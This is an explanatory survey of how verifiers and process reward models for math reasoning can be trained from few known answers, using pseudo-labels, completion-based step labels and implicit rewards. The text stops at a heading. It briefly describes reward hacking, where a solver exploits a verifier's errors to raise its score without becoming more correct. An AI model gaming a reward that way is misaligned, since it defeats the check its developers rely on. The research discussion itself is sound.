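# Using unlabelled questions to improve a verifier trained on limited ground-truth labels

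## What a verifier learns from, and what an unanswered question can add

A verifier is a machine-learning model that scores whether a proposed solution, or one part of it, is correct. The solutions usually come from another model, the solver, which today is most often a large language model that writes out its reasoning line by line. Most verifiers learn from questions with known answers. Developers sample many solutions from the solver, mark each one against the answer and train the verifier to predict the mark. Known answers, expert scores and formal proof checks are all forms of ground truth, meaning labels that come from outside the models being trained.

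Most available questions are unlabelled, meaning they have no ground truth. If a verifier could learn from these as well, a small set of ground-truth answers would be much more useful. But the models themselves would have to label the remaining questions, and some of those labels would be wrong.

### Outcome verifiers, process verifiers and preference reward models

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, and the question is how many cookies each person gets. Four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen, or 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

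An outcome verifier learns only from whether the final answer was right. It takes a question and a complete solution and outputs one probability. Suppose a solution treats a dozen as ten, gets 80 cookies and answers 5. It enters the training set labelled incorrect. Another solution that just adds the four and the two to get 6 is labelled correct, because the label doesn't take the reasoning into account. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that their training data contained false positives of this sort.

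A process verifier scores each step of a solution. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), an outcome verifier gives a solution x to question q a single probability, p = ORM(q, x), while a process verifier gives each step t its own probability, p_t = PRM([q, x_1, …, x_(t−1)], x_t). Training a process verifier therefore requires step labels, which mark each step as correct or incorrect. The solution that treats a dozen as ten has a correct first step (8 dozen) and an incorrect second step (80 cookies). The solution that adds four and two has an incorrect first step, although its final answer is correct. To rank whole solutions, developers must combine the step scores into one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplied them, so steps scoring 0.95, 0.10 and 0.60 would give the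 solution a score of 0.057.

In practice the two types overlap. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained outcome verifiers to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be correct. To their surprise, the predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels used in training. They cautioned that the effect might be specific to GSM8K.

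Many requests have no single correct answer, so their labels come from comparing responses. A preference reward model takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that people would prefer one to the other. For example, if one response to the cookie question shows all three steps and another gives only the number 6, both are right, but a pupil asking for help would probably prefer the one with the steps. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, trained language models to output the letter A or B for the better response, and used the probability of the letter as the score. They shuffled the order of the responses because position alone can influence the result.

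Developers use verifiers in two ways, one of which is to choose among finished solutions. In best-of-N sampling, the solver writes N solutions and the one the verifier scores highest becomes the answer. Cobbe and colleagues used N = 100 and reported that this improved results on GSM8K about as much as making the model 30 times larger would. Lightman and colleagues used a process verifier in the same way on 500 problems from MATH, a harder dataset, and solved 78.2% of them.

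The other use is in training, where the verifier's score serves as a reward. The solver writes solutions, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The solver can learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes, raising its score without its solutions becoming more correct. This is called reward hacking, and *VeriGate* (2026) gives it as the reason to avoid process verifiers as the main source of reward. Selection has a milder form of the problem. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose until the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from, then began to fall. They attribute the fall to larger pools being more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

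### Why answers are scarcer than questions

A program can compare a number with a known answer or run tests on code. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these tasks with creative writing, open-ended questions and complex computer tasks, where several outcomes may be valid. Within mathematics, proofs are a difficult case because the question already states the conclusion. There is no final answer to compare, so a grader has to read the whole argument.

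In law and medicine, the obstacle is cost. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* that textbooks, public question collections and websites supply problem statements cheaply, but a correct answer needs an expert. They estimate that specialist labels usually number in the low hundreds, and they designed their experiments around 200. They calculate that 200 labels are enough to measure a verifier's accuracy to within about seven percentage points, but this doesn't establish whether 200 are enough to train a good verifier.

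Step labels are more expensive still, even where final answers are free. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution. They discarded about a fifth of the data, removing ambiguous problems and the work of annotators who often disagreed with others, which left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Few organisations can pay for that, and later researchers looked for substitutes, such as sampling many completions from a given step and counting how many reach the known answer.

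### The self-training loop

Self-training means training a model, in this case a verifier, on labels that it or an earlier version of it produced. These labels are called pseudo-labels. Training uses them as if they were true, although nothing outside the models has confirmed them.

1. Train the verifier on solutions to the labelled questions, marked against the known answers.
2. Sample solutions to the unlabelled questions from the solver.
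3. Run the verifier on these solutions and record its verdicts as pseudo-labels.
4. Discard every pseudo-label that falls below a confidence threshold.
5. Retrain on the labelled data together with the remaining pseudo-labels, and return to step 2 if another round seems worthwhile.

Step 5 can update either model. He et al. retrained the preference reward model, using only comparisons in which the model gave its chosen response a probability of at least 0.8. Kato et al. retrained the solver, using only solutions for which the verifier's verdict was "true" and its entropy was below a cut-off. Entropy, −Σ p log p over the verifier's possible outputs, is low when nearly all the probability is on one output.

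The loop is much older than language models that solve word problems. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) traces it to work by Yarowsky in 1995. Co-training followed in 1998, using two separate views of each example, such as the words on a web page and the links leading to it, either of which is enough to predict the label. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) gave a general formulation that rewards a classifier for making confident predictions on unlabelled examples. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) brought the idea to deep neural networks by training on the class with the highest predicted probability as though it were the true label. Lee showed that this is in effect entropy minimisation.

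The first verifiers for mathematics used no unlabelled questions. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs on 7,500 problems with answers, sampling 100 solutions to each. They found that with small training sets a verifier gave no benefit over ordinary training of the solver, and suggested that it was fitting the particular answers before learning anything general about correct reasoning. This makes unlabelled questions attractive, since a few hundred labelled ones may be too few for a verifier to help.

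Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process supervision and found similar rates of wrong final answers but different rates of faulty reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, at least 12.4% contained a faulty step when the solver had trained directly against final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. Lightman and colleagues, using a stronger model and far more labels, found that process verifiers clearly outperformed outcome verifiers on final answers too.

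Lightman and colleagues already used model-made labels in one of their smaller experiments. Human step labels were too expensive for repeated comparisons, so they used their large process verifier to label training data for small ones. Small verifiers trained on its outcome labels did better than those trained on labels from checking the final answer, because the large verifier caught solutions that were right by luck. A pseudo-label can therefore be more useful than a ground-truth label if the ground truth measures the wrong thing. However, the large verifier had learned from 800,000 human judgements, and most methods for unlabelled questions have nothing comparable to start from.

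### How a model can learn from labels it made itself

It is not obvious that the loop should work, because self-training cannot create information that the model did not already contain. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, basing it on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory.

Grandvalet and Bengio had derived a similar result for classifiers. In ordinary maximum-likelihood training, each example contributes the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to the labels it might have. For a labelled example, this is the log probability of its one label. An unlabelled example might have any label, so the probabilities add up to 1 and it contributes log 1, which is zero. It contributes something only if the modeller assumes some relation between what the examples look like and which label they have.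 Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes are well separated, and expressed this by subtracting λ times the entropy of the predictions on unlabelled data from the training objective. Setting λ = 1 gives self-training.

Their simulations show how much the benefit of unlabelled data depends on the assumption. With two separated clusters of points, the entropy term reduced average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a model that had every label. They then redrew the class boundary to cut through the middle of each cluster. The error of a rival method, which fitted the clusters directly, rose steadily as unlabelled data was added. The entropy method did about as well as training on the labelled data alone, because tests on the labelled examples had set λ close to zero. The known answers were therefore also used to check whether to give the unlabelled data any weight.

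For verifiers, the literature offers four candidate explanations of where a gain could come from, and they are compatible with one another.

A few hundred labelled questions cover only a small part of the subject. Unlabelled questions expose the verifier to many more kinds of problem and error, and correct pseudo-labels (labels assigned by a model) may then outweigh incorrect ones. Wei and colleagues proved a version of this for classifiers trained to give the same label to neighbouring examples, which are slight alterations of one another. They assume that neighbours rarely belong to different classes. They also assume expansion, which means that within a class, the neighbourhood of any small set of examples is at least c times as large as the set, for some c above 1. A small group of wrongly labelled examples then has correctly labelled neighbours numbering at least c − 1 times its size,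 and training for consistency corrects the group. The result explains how a model can become more accurate than the one that made its labels.

Mathematical solutions don't fit these assumptions well. Changing a 12 to a 10 in the cookie problem barely alters the text but makes a correct solution wrong, while renaming Beth doesn't affect correctness. The theorem is relevant to verifiers only to the extent that training treats a solution with a changed name as a neighbour of the original, and one with a changed number as different from it.

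**Selecting reliable cases.** He and colleagues warn that training on every pseudo-label leaves a model unchanged, since the labels are its own most probable outputs. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding the consistency requirement, while most practical methods filter the pseudo-labels. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes *pseudo-labelling with a threshold* as sharpening predictions only on examples where the model was already fairly certain. The filter helps if the model's more confident predictions are more often correct. However, the examples it keeps tend to be those from which the model has least to learn, and it keeps confident verdicts whether they are right or wrong.

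Using more compute per label can make the label more accurate. One way is to sample several answers to a question and take the most frequent one, called the majority vote. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compares the majority vote with a single sampled answer and finds the vote more accurate on three of its test sets. Whether voting helps depends on how often the solver is right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the solver picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of five independent samples is then right 68% of the time. If the solver is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single sample.

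Huang and colleagues base their answer to the information-theory objection on this kind of effort. In their account, the model already contains the knowledge, but extracting it takes a lot of computation. Finding the most probable response to a prompt can be computationally intractable in the worst case, while computing the probability of a given response is easy. One can sample N responses, keep the one the model rates most probable, and train the model on it, so that it later produces in one attempt what used to take N. This adds no new information to the model but makes it more accurate for the same amount of computation per answer. The method depends on the original model producing good responses often enough for sampling to find them, and on it giving higher probabilities to correct responses.

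Cobbe and colleagues took judging a solution to be generally easier than producing one, and Kato and colleagues base their method on the same premise. Complexity theory has a parallel in puzzles whose solutions are quick to check but seem to require a long search to find. Whether such a search is ever unavoidable is the P versus NP question. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) draws this parallel but adds that when a verifier judges quality only approximately, using it to select outputs improves their average quality and guarantees nothing about any particular one.

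The premise is also weakest for the kind of problem verifiers were first developed on. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) rates checking as much less work than solving for logical constraint problems, somewhat less for systems of linear equations, and about the same for arithmetic and word problems. The cookie problem is typical. To check the answer 6, you multiply it by 16 to get 96, but you still have to work out how many cookies Beth baked.

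*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the advantage directly as a generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the solutions that remain after a model filters its own output minus the accuracy before filtering. On factual questions the gap was below one percentage point for every model tested, presumably because a model that does not know a fact cannot recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking ought to be easy, only the largest models had a substantial gap. One 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles without filtering and gained 17 percentage points with it, while smaller models in the same family gained nothing. The smallest models had no gap on mathematics either.

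Training a model to solve problems does not always make it a better judge of solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one version of each of three small models to solve mathematics problems with known answers, and another to judge its own solutions. They then tested how accurately each version judged another model's solutions. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 46.0% after training to solve, and to 62.3% after training to judge. The middle one became a worse judge after training to solve, while the largest improved by about the same amount from either kind of training. Still, these results suggest that the advantage of judging over solving depends partly on training with labelled questions, so it cannot be assumed in a loop that starts with very few of them.

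### Confirmation bias and the cost of wrong labels

The main danger in the loop is confirmation bias, in which a model trains on its own mistakes and becomes more certain of them. If a verifier accepts solutions that treat a dozen as ten, those solutions enter the next training set labelled as correct. The retrained verifier then gives similar solutions higher scores, so more of them pass the confidence threshold and enter the following round. The threshold cannot filter out these errors once the verifier scores them highly.

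Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the effect in image classification. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling with 4,000 labelled images gave an error of 11.4%. Training on blends of two images and their labels, which makes a network less confident, reduced the error to 7.2%. With only 500 labelled images, the error was 32.1% even with blending. A training batch of 100 images then contained about one with a true label, so the network learned mostly from pseudo-labels. To correct this, they guaranteed a minimum number of truly labelled images in every batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise finds that the bias worsens as labels become fewer, and that accurate pseudo-labels matter most early in training.

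Language models show related problems. When Song and colleagues repeated their filter-and-retrain cycle, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every model size. They also found that a large set of samples became less likely to contain a correct answer. They suspect that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones for some questions. In more severe cases, a model's self-generated reward can stay high while its true accuracy falls sharply.

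The number of wrong labels that enter the loop depends on both the questions and the verifier. For example, a verifier might judge 1,000 solutions from a solver, accepting 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Solver right 40% of the time | Solver right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 400 | 100 |
| Right solutions accepted | 320 | 80 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 120 | 180 |
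| Share of accepted solutions that are right | 73% | 31% |

The verifier is equally good in both columns, but more of the solutions to the harder questions are wrong, so it accepts more wrong ones. In general, if the solver is right with probability p, the share of accepted solutions that are right is 0.8p ÷ (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)). Acceptance multiplies the odds of being right by four, so odds of one to nine become four to nine. For 90% of accepted solutions to the harder questions to be right, a verifier that still accepted 80% of right solutions could accept only about 1% of wrong ones.

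By Song and colleagues' measure, both columns show a sizeable gap, of 33 and 21 percentage points. A loop can therefore improve on the solver's raw output and still train on labels that are mostly wrong. The damage also depends on which labels the loop uses. On the harder questions, only 31% of the accepted solutions are correct, and a solver that trains on accepted solutions uses no other labels. A verifier that also trains on rejections gets 740 more labels from these questions, 97% of them correct.

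The calculation assumes that the verifier performs as well on hard questions as on easy ones, which is generous. Verifiers trained on easy questions may do worse on hard ones, and Song and colleagues found that the errors of stronger solvers are harder to detect. If a second verifier had the same error rates but its mistakes were independent of the first one's, 64% of the solutions to the harder questions that both accepted would be right. If the two made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 31%.

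## Turning known final answers into labels for each step

A known final answer labels a whole solution, but a process verifier needs a label for every step. Automatic step labels usually come from sampling, in which a solver continues from a given step several times. If it often reaches the known answer, the step was probably sound. A verifier trained on these labels is an obvious starting point for questions without known answers, but its errors would carry over into any pseudo-labels it produced.

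### Counting the completions that reach the answer

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the known answer. To label a step, the solver takes the question and the solution up to and including that step, then generates K completions. A program compares the final answer of each completion with the known answer. If k of the K final answers match, the soft label is k/K. The hard label is 1 if at least one matches, and 0 otherwise.

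In the cookie problem, the known answer is 6. Suppose the second step of a solution correctly gives 96 cookies, and K = 8. Seven completions might divide by 16 and reach 6 while one contains a mistake, giving a soft label of 0.875 and a hard label of 1. In the solution that treats a dozen as ten, the second step gives 80 cookies, and most completions end with 5. If two of the eight correct the count and reach 6, the soft label is 0.25, but the hard label is still 1.

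The verifier outputs a probability p_t for each step t, and training minimises the cross-entropy

−Σ_t [y_t log p_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − p_t)],

where y_t is the hard or soft label. With hard labels this is ordinary classification into correct and incorrect steps. With soft labels the verifier learns to predict the fraction itself.

*Math-Shepherd* used eight completions per step, written by a 7-billion-parameter model called LLemma. It then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning with the verifier's step scores as the reward. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. When the verifier also chose among the trained model's solutions, accuracy reached 89.1% and 43.5%.

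In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) independently developed nearly the same method, which they called Model-induced Process Supervision (MiPS). They trained a process verifier on soft labels and compared it with an outcome verifier that used the same known answers. The process verifier was better by 0.67 percentage points on GSM8K, 4.16 on MATH and 0.92 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks checked by hidden tests instead of a known answer. Step labels therefore produced a somewhat better verifier from the same ground truth, though only the gain on MATH is large.

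Neither method can label the steps of a solution if the question has no known answer. The solver could still write the completions, but there would be no answer to compare them with, so k would be undefined. Methods for questions without known answers need another signal, such as changes in a verifier's confidence from one step to the next (AutoPSV) or repeated verification of the same step.

### Where the noise comes from

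The count estimates how likely this particular solver is to reach the answer from this point, but whether the step is correct does not depend on who continues from it. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe this as the difference between a verifier, which judges the current step, and a value model, which predicts future success. Labels made from completions train a value model, even if developers then use it as a verifier.

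The solver may usually fail after a correct step if the problem is hard and much work remains. A flawed step may also be easy to recover from, because the solver notices the mistake and corrects it. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this noise using the formula 1 − (1 − r)^K for the chance of a positive hard label, where r is the chance that one completion reaches the known answer and K is the number of completions.

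With K = 8, if the solver succeeds 10% of the time from a correct step, all eight completions fail with probability 0.9⁸, so the method marks the step wrong 43% of the time. If the solver recovers 20% of the time from a flawed step, at least one completion succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, so the method marks the step correct 83% of the time. A larger K makes the first error less common and the second more common.

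| Completions per step | Chance of marking the correct step wrong | Chance of marking the flawed step correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 59% |
| 8 | 43% | 83% |
| 16 | 19% | 97% |

Sampling more completions per step makes it more likely that a correct step is labelled correct, but also that a flawed one is. *Math-Shepherd* reports signs of this in a manual check of 160 GSM8K steps. Hard labels agreed with the human verdict 86% of the time at K = 4 completions per step, and agreement fell at larger K as false positives appeared.

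Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing rule, but they can still rank a flawed step above a correct one. In the example, they average 0.10 for the correct step and 0.20 for the flawed one. Sampling a thousand completions per step would estimate these averages more precisely but would not correct the ranking.

A stricter cut-off doesn't help much either. If a positive label required two successes out of eight, the method would mark the flawed step correct only 50% of the time, but would mark the correct step wrong 81% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried cut-offs from 1/8 to 7/8 on 3 million training samples, and performance fell as the cut-off rose. Li and colleagues found the same on visual mathematics problems. Both groups recommend accepting a step if even one completion succeeds.

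The best way to combine step scores also depends on the kind of label. Lightman and colleagues, who used human labels, multiplied the scores. Suppose the scores instead estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from each step. A correct four-step solution to a hard problem might score 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0, rising as less work remains. The product is 0.072, although every step is right. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer rules that emphasise high scores, such as taking the maximum. On GSM8K, with three 7-billion-parameter models, soft labels with the maximum gave 54.7%, 72.4% and 80.3%, against 52.4%, 70.8% and 79.2% for hard labels with the minimum, the combination used in *Math-Shepherd*. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend using the score of the last step, which is based on the whole solution. They concede that this departs from the purpose of a process verifier, because it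 comes close to checking only the final answer.

### How wrong the labels are

ProcessBench is the main test of whether a verifier can find errors. It contains 3,400 solutions in which human annotators marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The problems range from GSM8K and MATH to two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often the verifier locates the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a solution with no errors, so a verifier that accepts everything scores zero.

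Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of step labels. They used completions to label each step of 860,000 solutions, then had a 72-billion-parameter language model judge the same steps. They trained another verifier on the human labels collected by Lightman and colleagues. For best-of-8 selection, they averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | F1 on GSM8K problems | F1 on Omni-MATH problems | Average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
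|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Labelling steps with completions produced the best verifier on grade-school problems, where the solver seldom fails for reasons unrelated to the step. On olympiad problems it produced by far the worst, even though the verifier trained on human labels had only been trained on solutions to MATH problems.

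Best-of-8 selection ranks the three verifiers in the opposite order. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which become more common as problems get harder. Best-of-N counts such a solution as a success, so a verifier that correctly rejects it scores lower. ProcessBench contains several hundred of these solutions. A verifier trained on the published *Math-Shepherd* labels located the error in 3.8% of them on average, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are also small, and a plain majority vote (66.2%) beat all three verifiers. Best-of-N results alone are therefore weak evidence that a verifier judges steps well.

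Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, had four small models label the ProcessBench solutions, using eight completions per step, and compared the first error each model found with the one humans had marked. The models placed the error too early most often on questions they rarely solved, where they failed even from correct steps. Placing it too late depended more on the model. A strong mathematics model did this mostly on questions it usually solved, because it could repair an error and still reach the answer. A better solver is therefore less likely to place the error too early, but it can be more likely to place it too late.

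Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with the human labels of Lightman and colleagues on MATH problems. With eight completions per step, the two agreed on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which of seven models generated the completions. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Agreement was well below the 86% in *Math-Shepherd*, but that check used easier, grade-school problems.

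One example asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution divides by 3 and then by 7, leaving 481, and wrongly treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. A verifier trained on plain hard labels gave this incorrect step 88.9 out of 100. In another problem, it gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 to 23 in base 10.

### Repairing the labels

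Zhang and colleagues filtered their labels by keeping a solution only if the completions and the 72-billion-parameter judge placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. Training on these was clearly better than training on all the completion labels and about as good as training on all the judge's labels. The filter works to the extent that the two sources make different mistakes. The judge doesn't need to finish the problem, so a long remaining calculation affects its labels less, and an error it has found still counts even if later steps recover from it.

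Hard and soft labels gave similar results on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were much better after filtering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference. Their final 7-billion-parameter verifier, trained on 1.5 million filtered samples, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.2 for the judge, so it did not simply copy the judge. The method still needs a model ten times the verifier's size to check every solution.

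Ding and colleagues try to do without such a judge. Their method, SCAN, uses "self-confidence", the share of the solver's own attempts at a question that reach the known answer. Despite its name, self-confidence measures accuracy and requires ground truth. When it is high, SCAN labels every step correct in solutions with the right final answer, without sampling completions from each step. This saves a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution would otherwise need 80 completions at K = 8. For solutions with a wrong final answer, SCAN samples completions only if self-confidence is above a cut-off.

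SCAN then softens the labels near the apparent error. Completions tend to locate an error approximately, often a step or two late, so SCAN gives soft labels to the first step with no successes and the two steps before it. Earlier steps keep hard labels. To compensate for the solver's weakness, SCAN divides each soft label by self-confidence and caps the result at 1. A flawed step with a 20% recovery rate, on a question the solver gets right 80% of the time, would get a label of 0.25. A correct step with a 10% success rate, on a question the solver gets right 10% of the time, would get a label of 1. In practice, SCAN filters out questions like the second one because the solver so rarely answers them correctly.

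With 7,500 known answers from MATH and a 1.5-billion-parameter solver, SCAN produced 101,000 training samples, and the resulting verifier scored 56.8 on ProcessBench. Adding 97,000 samples from two other models raised this to 59.1. The paper's main comparison is with the same base model, which scored 19.9 when asked to find errors. A stronger baseline, the verifier trained on human labels, scored 56.5. SCAN's advantage over it lies mainly in the easy problems. On OlympiadBench, SCAN scored 45.9 to the human-trained verifier's 50.7, and it accepted fewer than half of the correct solutions, while the human-trained verifier accepted 87%. Selecting questions that the solver can answer gives cleaner labels, but it leaves few hard problems in the verifier's training data.

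To address recovery, Xie and colleagues have a language model read each successful completion and decide whether it reached the answer by correcting the step in question. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. This can remove false positives but not false negatives, since a failed completion gives no evidence about which step was at fault. They use self-training to address the false negatives. They train a verifier on the corrected labels, have it score the same steps again, and replace any label that differs from its score by more than a threshold. They do this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

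On 128,000 solutions, the ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with plain hard labels to 44.3 with corrected labels, and to 57.4 after the rounds of relabelling. The score for the false claim that 481 is prime fell from 88.9 to 42.6 and then to 35.8, while the score for the correct base-3 conversion rose to about 90.

The relabelling rounds could easily have produced confirmation bias. Xie and colleagues argue that the corrected labels contain little noise, so strong disagreement between the verifier and a label more likely indicates a bad label than a bad verifier. Their figures only partly support this, because with the judge they used for training, 31% to 33% of the corrected labels still differed from human ones. More plausibly, the verifier improved because the remaining errors were scattered enough for it to learn the general pattern despite them. The method also keeps each label unless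 the verifier strongly disagrees with it, so most of the supervision still comes from known answers.

Another approach keeps the labels and trains the verifier to estimate how reliable its own scores are. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this because k successes out of K are a small sample. Their verifier, BetaPRM, predicts a mean success chance μ and a concentration κ, which together define a Beta distribution over the true chance. Its standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)), so a prediction of 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.29 if κ = 2 and 0.07 if κ = 50. The training loss is the negative log probability of observing exactly k successes under this distribution, which penalises a confident prediction far from the observed count more than a vague one.

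The tests of BetaPRM used mathematics problems with images, four base models and 16 completions per step. In best-of-16 selection, marking down solutions with many uncertain steps improved average accuracy by 1.29 to 3.37 percentage points over a standard verifier trained on soft labels. Using the uncertainty estimates to stop sampling once one solution was reliably ahead reduced the amount of generated text by up to 33.57% and slightly improved accuracy.

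BetaPRM hardly changed the verifier's ability to detect errors, as would be expected from the earlier example. It models the randomness of a small sample, so a flawed step that the solver reliably recovers from would still get a high, confident score. On the same benchmark of human-labelled steps, with the base model InternVL2.5-8B, the standard verifier scored 61.5 and BetaPRM 61.0. The standard verifier was also a fairly weak comparison, since the group's earlier study of data efficiency had already reached 65.1 with the same training set and ordinary hard labels.

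In that earlier study, Li and colleagues examined which solutions are worth training on. Their dataset had 565,000 solutions with 3.17 million steps, and hard labels marked only 3.57% of the steps as wrong. A verifier trained on a random quarter of the solutions was almost as good as one trained on the full set, so they concluded that noise was limiting training more than a shortage of data. In their simplified model, an ideal verifier gives a step probability q of being correct, and each label has a chance η of being flipped. The average squared size of a training update is then proportional to (1 − 4η)q(1 − q) + η. Noise shrinks the first term, which reflects how informative the step is, and adds a second term that doesn't depend on the step. At η = 0.1, the first term is 60% of its noise-free size.

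Steps with only one or two successes out of 16 are the most likely to have flipped labels. Li and colleagues therefore rank each solution by (p(1 − p) + 0.05) × R, where p is the share of its steps with positive labels and R is the average success rate of those steps. A solution with half its steps positive and R = 0.8 scores 0.24. One with only positive steps and R = 0.9 scores 0.045, because it has no negative steps to contrast with the positive ones. A verifier trained on the top 10% of solutions scored 65.5, compared with 65.1 for one trained on the full dataset. A second base model needed the top 25% to match its full-data result. The ranking uses only the counts already in the dataset.

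### Step scores from outcome labels alone

Sampling completions from every step is expensive, and a cheaper approach trains only on whether the final answer was right. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) shows that a suitably built outcome verifier gives step scores automatically. The verifier is itself a language model, which starts as a copy of a fixed reference model. Its score for a solution y is

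r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the text, and β is a constant. Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per step. *AgentRM* (2025) gives the score of step t as β log [π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)], where a_t is the step and s_t is everything before it. If the reference model gives a step a probability of 0.08 and the trained model gives it 0.02, the step scores β log 0.25, or −1.39β. This negative score marks the step as typical of solutions that fail. Researchers call these scores implicit process rewards.

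In selecting solutions to MATH problems, the implicit verifier outperformed a *Math-Shepherd*-style baseline with less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding *Math-Shepherd* step labels brought no further improvement. The implicit verifier does less well at locating errors. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) reports a ProcessBench score of 23.8 for the original method, which sums the terms up to the current step, and 25.4 when each step is scored separately. Two larger verifiers of the same type scored about 31 in tests by Zhang and colleagues. One likely reason is that training compares only the total with the outcome. A failed solution can therefore receive the right total even when its step scores place the error at the wrong step, and best-of-N selection would not reveal this.

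*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler rule, copying the final answer's label to every step. All steps of the cookie solution that treats a dozen as ten are then labelled wrong, including the correct first one, while all steps of the solution that gets 6 by adding four and two are labelled correct. To limit the effect of incorrect labels, the verifier divides its probability between right, wrong and a third option called the buffer. If the label is "wrong", the loss is the negative logarithm of the sum of the wrong and buffer probabilities.

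Suppose the verifier assigns that correct first step a probability of 0.6 for right, 0.1 for wrong and 0.3 for the buffer. Without the buffer, the loss would be −log 0.1 = 2.30, which would push the verifier strongly towards calling the step wrong. With the buffer, the loss is −log(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.92. But the verifier could then avoid all loss by putting all the probability in the buffer, so Sun and colleagues count the buffer only some of the time, at random. They also remove it for the last step, where the final answer is the best evidence of correctness, and give that step three times the normal weight.

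On ProcessBench, FreePRM scored 53.0, compared with 28.9 for a verifier trained on the same data with the *Math-Shepherd* step labels. FreePRM's score depends heavily on the random buffer and the extra weight. In tests on a fifth of the data, it scored 28.5 with neither, 34.3 with the random buffer alone and 49.1 with both. It is surprising that such crude labels did better than labels based on eight completions per step. This is partly because LLemma was a fairly weak solver, and Zhang and colleagues got 40.1 from completions by stronger models. Some of FreePRM's advantage may also be due to chance, since its score fell from 49.1 to 41.7 when the training data doubled from 20% to 40% of the total, before rising again.

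*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) groups FreePRM and implicit rewards as methods that need no step labels. Both still need known final answers. Without a known answer, FreePRM has no label to copy to the steps, and nothing determines whether training should raise or lower an implicit verifier's score for a solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also notes that implicit rewards need known answers, and contrasts them with its own method, which uses neither step labels nor known answers.

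## AutoPSV: labelling steps on questions that have no answers

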